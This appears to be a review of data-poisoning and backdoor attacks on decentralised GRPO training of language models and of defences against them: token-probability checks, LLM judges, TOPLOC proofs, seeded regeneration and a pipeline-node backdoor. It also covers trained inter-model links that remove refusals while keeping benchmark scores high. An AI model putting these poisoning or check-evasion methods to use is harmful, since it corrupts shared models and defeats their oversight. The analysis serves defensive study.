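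That is plausible, but the comparison changes both how prompts are chosen and what the attack contains. The attacker's freedom to pick relevant questions may matter more than its control over whole groups of answers. Suppose 1% of all questions involve 2 + 2, and the attacker provides 5% of the questions in training. If it picks only questions with this sum, they make up 5% of the batch, while those from honest nodes make up about 0.95%. The attacker then writes about 84% of the answers the model trains on for this sum.

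An attacker that generates whole groups of answers to its own prompts does gain one advantage, because it also decides how many answers in each group fail. When the nodes share prompts, the attacker's influence disappears once the honest nodes answer every question correctly.

The attack needs some answers in the group to fail. The advantages in a group add up to zero, so if all 12 answers contained the false sum, the pushes towards it and away from it would roughly cancel out. If every answer that isn't poisoned is wrong, the total push towards the poisoned content is proportional to √(q(1−q)), where q is the poisoned share of the group. This push is largest when half the answers are poisoned, and is still 80% as large when one fifth are.

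### Screening answers before the update

GRPO can include a KL penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point. Blagoev and colleagues tested two penalty weights against the inserted phrase. Both gave minimal protection and slowed legitimate learning. Like a trust region, the penalty limits useful changes as well as harmful ones.

They rejected discarding answers with unusual rewards because a correct answer may be an outlier early in training, and the model has to learn from it.

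The first defence checks token probabilities. Honest nodes choose each token from the 50 that the model considers most likely, so a receiving node can run the answer through its own model once and reject it if any token falls outside the top 50. This stopped the inserted phrase and the code import. It didn't stop the false arithmetic, probably because "5" is among the 50 most likely tokens after "2 + 2 =". It didn't stop the long answers either, because the model had written them. The check requires all nodes to run the same model, and it doesn't limit how many fairly unlikely tokens an answer may contain.

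The second defence asks another language model to judge each answer. If the judge considers an answer malicious, its reward becomes 0. This works even when the nodes run different models. The defence used a Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion parameters, which had to write down its criticisms before deciding. Blagoev and colleagues also measured what happened without the written criticism and with judges of other sizes:

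| Judge | False arithmetic accepted | Inserted phrase accepted | Honest answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters | 1.54% | 3.75% | 74.75% |
| 14 billion, decision only | 19.44% | 86% | 95% |
| 7 billion | 7.4% | 38% | 83.2% |
| 32 billion | 1.23% | 37% | 96% |

A larger judge isn't always better. The 32-billion-parameter model was good at detecting false sums but often failed to flag the irrelevant phrase, perhaps because it mainly checked the maths.

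The 14-billion-parameter judge catches the most poisoned answers overall, but it rejects about a quarter of the honest solutions, which came from the dataset's answer key. If all 12 answers to a question are honest and correct, GRPO should leave the model unchanged. If the judge wrongly rejects three of them, those three get an advantage of −1.73 and the other nine get +0.58. Random mistakes of this kind add noise, but if the judge consistently rejects a particular style, such as brief explanations, the model will learn to avoid it.

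During training, the judge completely stopped the inserted phrase and the code import. The false arithmetic still spread until about round 50, after which the honest models unlearned it. The judge's low acceptance rate in the separate test doesn't explain this delay. The judge also let the long answers through. Blagoev and colleagues suggest a length limit, but one low enough to stop padding may also cut off solutions to hard problems.

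The model in training failed as its own judge. At first it wrote too much gibberish to give a clear verdict. Later it approved everything, because GRPO rewarded it only for the answers, not for judging them correctly.

The abstract of *Hail to the Thief* overstates the defences when it claims that they prevent every attack except the long-answer one. The probability check missed the false arithmetic, and the judge stopped it only after a delay. The attackers also never adapted to either defence. Blagoev and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might add text that manipulates the judge, and leave this for future work. A limited search of preprints found no adaptive attack or independent replication.

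### Verifying how an answer was generated

A different approach is to check whether a node generated its answer as instructed, regardless of what the answer contains. Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025) used this approach in *INTELLECT-2* to train a 32-billion-parameter model with GRPO. Their company, Prime Intellect, let volunteers generate the answers on their own hardware but kept the model updates on trusted machines. The volunteers therefore had no models of their own that could be poisoned, but a bad answer that passed the checks could affect the shared model.

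The main check is a proof called TOPLOC, which Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025) designed to verify that a provider runs the model it claims to run. For every 32 tokens, the node records a compact summary of the 128 largest values in the model's last hidden layer. A validator runs the finished text through the correct model and compares the values. Checking is up to 100 times faster than generation because the validator can process all the tokens at once instead of generating them one by one.

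Graphics processors vary slightly in how they round numbers, so the validator has to tolerate some mismatches. In tests by Ong and colleagues, honest runs on various hardware produced at most 28 mismatches out of 128. Adding hidden instructions to the prompt produced at least 67. With a limit of 38 mismatches, TOPLOC classified every case correctly, including those where the node had used the wrong model.

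However, TOPLOC doesn't prove that the model chose the words. An attacker can write an answer by hand, run it through the correct model and record the resulting values, which will match the ones the validator gets from the same text. Ong and colleagues acknowledge that a provider could exploit this gap by letting a cheaper model choose the tokens. They also warn that small changes to the prompt or slight fine-tuning of the model are much harder to detect.

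Jaghouar and colleagues therefore add several other checks:

- **Token probabilities.** If another model wrote the text, many tokens will have a probability near 0 under the correct one, which shows up as a second peak in the distribution.
- **Endings.** An answer must reach the maximum length or end where the model gave the end-of-text token a probability above 0.1. This catches nodes that stop early to save money.
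- **Assigned questions.** A formula based on the node's address, the training step and the number of earlier submissions determines which questions a node gets.
- **Reported values.** Rewards and advantages must fall within set limits.

Assigning questions should make an attack like the false arithmetic harder, since the attacker can no longer pick only suitable questions. The probability check may still miss a short insertion, because ten unlikely tokens in an answer of 5,000 are only 0.2% of the text and may not create a visible second peak. A node could also report a reward of 1 for a wrong answer and stay within the limits on reported values, so a validator would have to recalculate the reward to catch it.

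If an answer fails a check, the node is penalised and removed from the system. Validators check only a random sample, which works well against someone who cheats routinely. If they check 10% of submissions, the chance that all the bad ones escape checking is about 0.5% for 50 bad submissions, but 59% for five. A bad answer that is checked will still pass if the checks can't detect what is wrong with it.

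INTELLECT-2 also has a length penalty that might discourage needlessly long answers. Each question comes with a target length, and the reward drops by 0.0003 for every token above or below it. An answer that is 2,000 tokens too long loses 0.6, which is more than half the reward for being correct. Jaghouar and colleagues introduced the penalty to let users control how long the model thinks, and did not test it against an attacker. The run also used a form of dual clipping to keep training stable, but this doesn't limit a poisoned answer that earns a positive advantage.

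*Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) describes a similar proof, which uses 32 hidden values per token to confirm that answers come from the correct version of the model. By itself, such a proof presumably shares TOPLOC's weakness with handwritten text. Blagoev and colleagues wrote that they knew of no active system that paid its participants, but Templar Research's *grail-v0* describes one that uses this type of proof. Payment gives participants a reason to skimp on the work even if they don't want to corrupt the model.

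### Fixing the random choices in advance

To close the gap that TOPLOC leaves, a validator has to check how the node chose each token. A language model picks tokens using random numbers, which a program generates from a starting number called a seed. If the model, the seed and every calculation are identical, the validator can regenerate the answer exactly. The validator would then detect a handwritten phrase or a false "5" even if its probability was high enough to pass the top-50 check.

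Blagoev and colleagues call this potentially the perfect defence, but did not implement it. The system would also have to assign the seed in advance, because a node that can choose its own could try many seeds and submit the longest correct answer, which would pass an exact check.

Exact regeneration also requires controlled hardware and software. *EigenAI* (2026) reports identical outputs in 10,000 runs on two machines with the same type of graphics processor. Between two different types, the model's scores differed by about one part in ten million. This rarely matters, but it can change a token when two options are almost tied, and the rest of the answer may then differ. Exact checks are therefore poorly suited to volunteers with mixed hardware.

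*DiFR* (2025) proposes a more tolerant check that compares each token with the prediction of a trusted copy of the model run with the same seed. Within 300 tokens, the check could almost perfectly distinguish a model with heavily rounded parameters from the original. It was built to check commercial providers, which is a different task from catching a few deliberately inserted words.

*Gumbel Substitution* (2026) applies the idea to reinforcement learning. The trainer calculates which token it would have picked at each position and compares it with the one it received. It accepts an answer only if at least 90% of its tokens match, ignoring positions where the model was at least 99% sure of the next token. Participants earn nothing for tokens that don't match.

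With the 90% threshold alone, an attacker could change up to 100 tokens in an answer with 1,000 counted positions, which is enough to insert an unwanted sentence. The result of a simple sum might not be counted at all, because the model is usually certain of it. *Gumbel Substitution* therefore also limits how far any token may fall short of the trainer's pick, and this limit would have to catch short insertions. The paper describes all its thresholds as provisional.

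Checking answers can't protect a system that divides the model between nodes. In *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* (2026), each node holds a few consecutive layers, and a malicious node in the middle gradually plants a backdoor in its own part without ever seeing the text. The experiments used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to copy example answers, but the paper argues that the attack would also work with reinforcement learning. Honest nodes could then run the corrupted model exactly as instructed and pass every check on how they generated their answers.

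### Language models trained to work as a team

Several language models can also work together on one task, for example with one planning and another solving. They usually exchange text, but some newer systems connect them with small trained networks, called links, that pass internal activations from one model to the next. Huzaifa, Mavali and Eisenhofer (2026), in *Safety of Latent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems*, used GRPO to attack these links while leaving the models unchanged.

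The links weakened safety even without an attacker. Huzaifa and colleagues scored three teams of models from 0 to 100 on how far they complied with harmful requests. The average was about 7 when the models exchanged text and 27.9 when they used links trained on harmless tasks. In the two-model team, the probability that the final model would begin with a refusal fell from 0.84 to 0.29. Training had rewarded the links for completing tasks but not for preserving refusals.

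The attacker then trained the links with GRPO, rewarding both harmful compliance and good answers to ordinary questions. The average score rose to 76.9, and accuracy on a maths test rose from 67.2% to 71.0%, so a developer who checked only the maths results would have missed the attack. Inspecting the individual models would not have exposed it either, because their parameters had not changed. Training the links again with a reward for safe behaviour substantially reduced the damage.

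The attacker must control how the links are trained, so this isn't a case of one agent poisoning its peers. A weaker attacker, who could only add harmful examples until they made up about 10% of the training data, raised the score to 58.2. However, those links learned by copying example answers, not through reinforcement learning.

*Train Locally, Learn Together* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the case of a compromised peer. Four copies of a model have different roles, train on their own data and regularly average their adapters, which are small sets of trainable parameters. One copy has had its ability to refuse removed before joint training begins. In a team where three analysts report to this copy, harmful requests succeeded 52.8% of the time before joint training and 26.4% afterwards.

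The result shows that joint training can repair an unsafe model that takes part in the training as the others do and doesn't try to mislead them. A harder test would have the compromised model attempt the takeover attack. Chen and colleagues also trained with direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers without PPO or GRPO.
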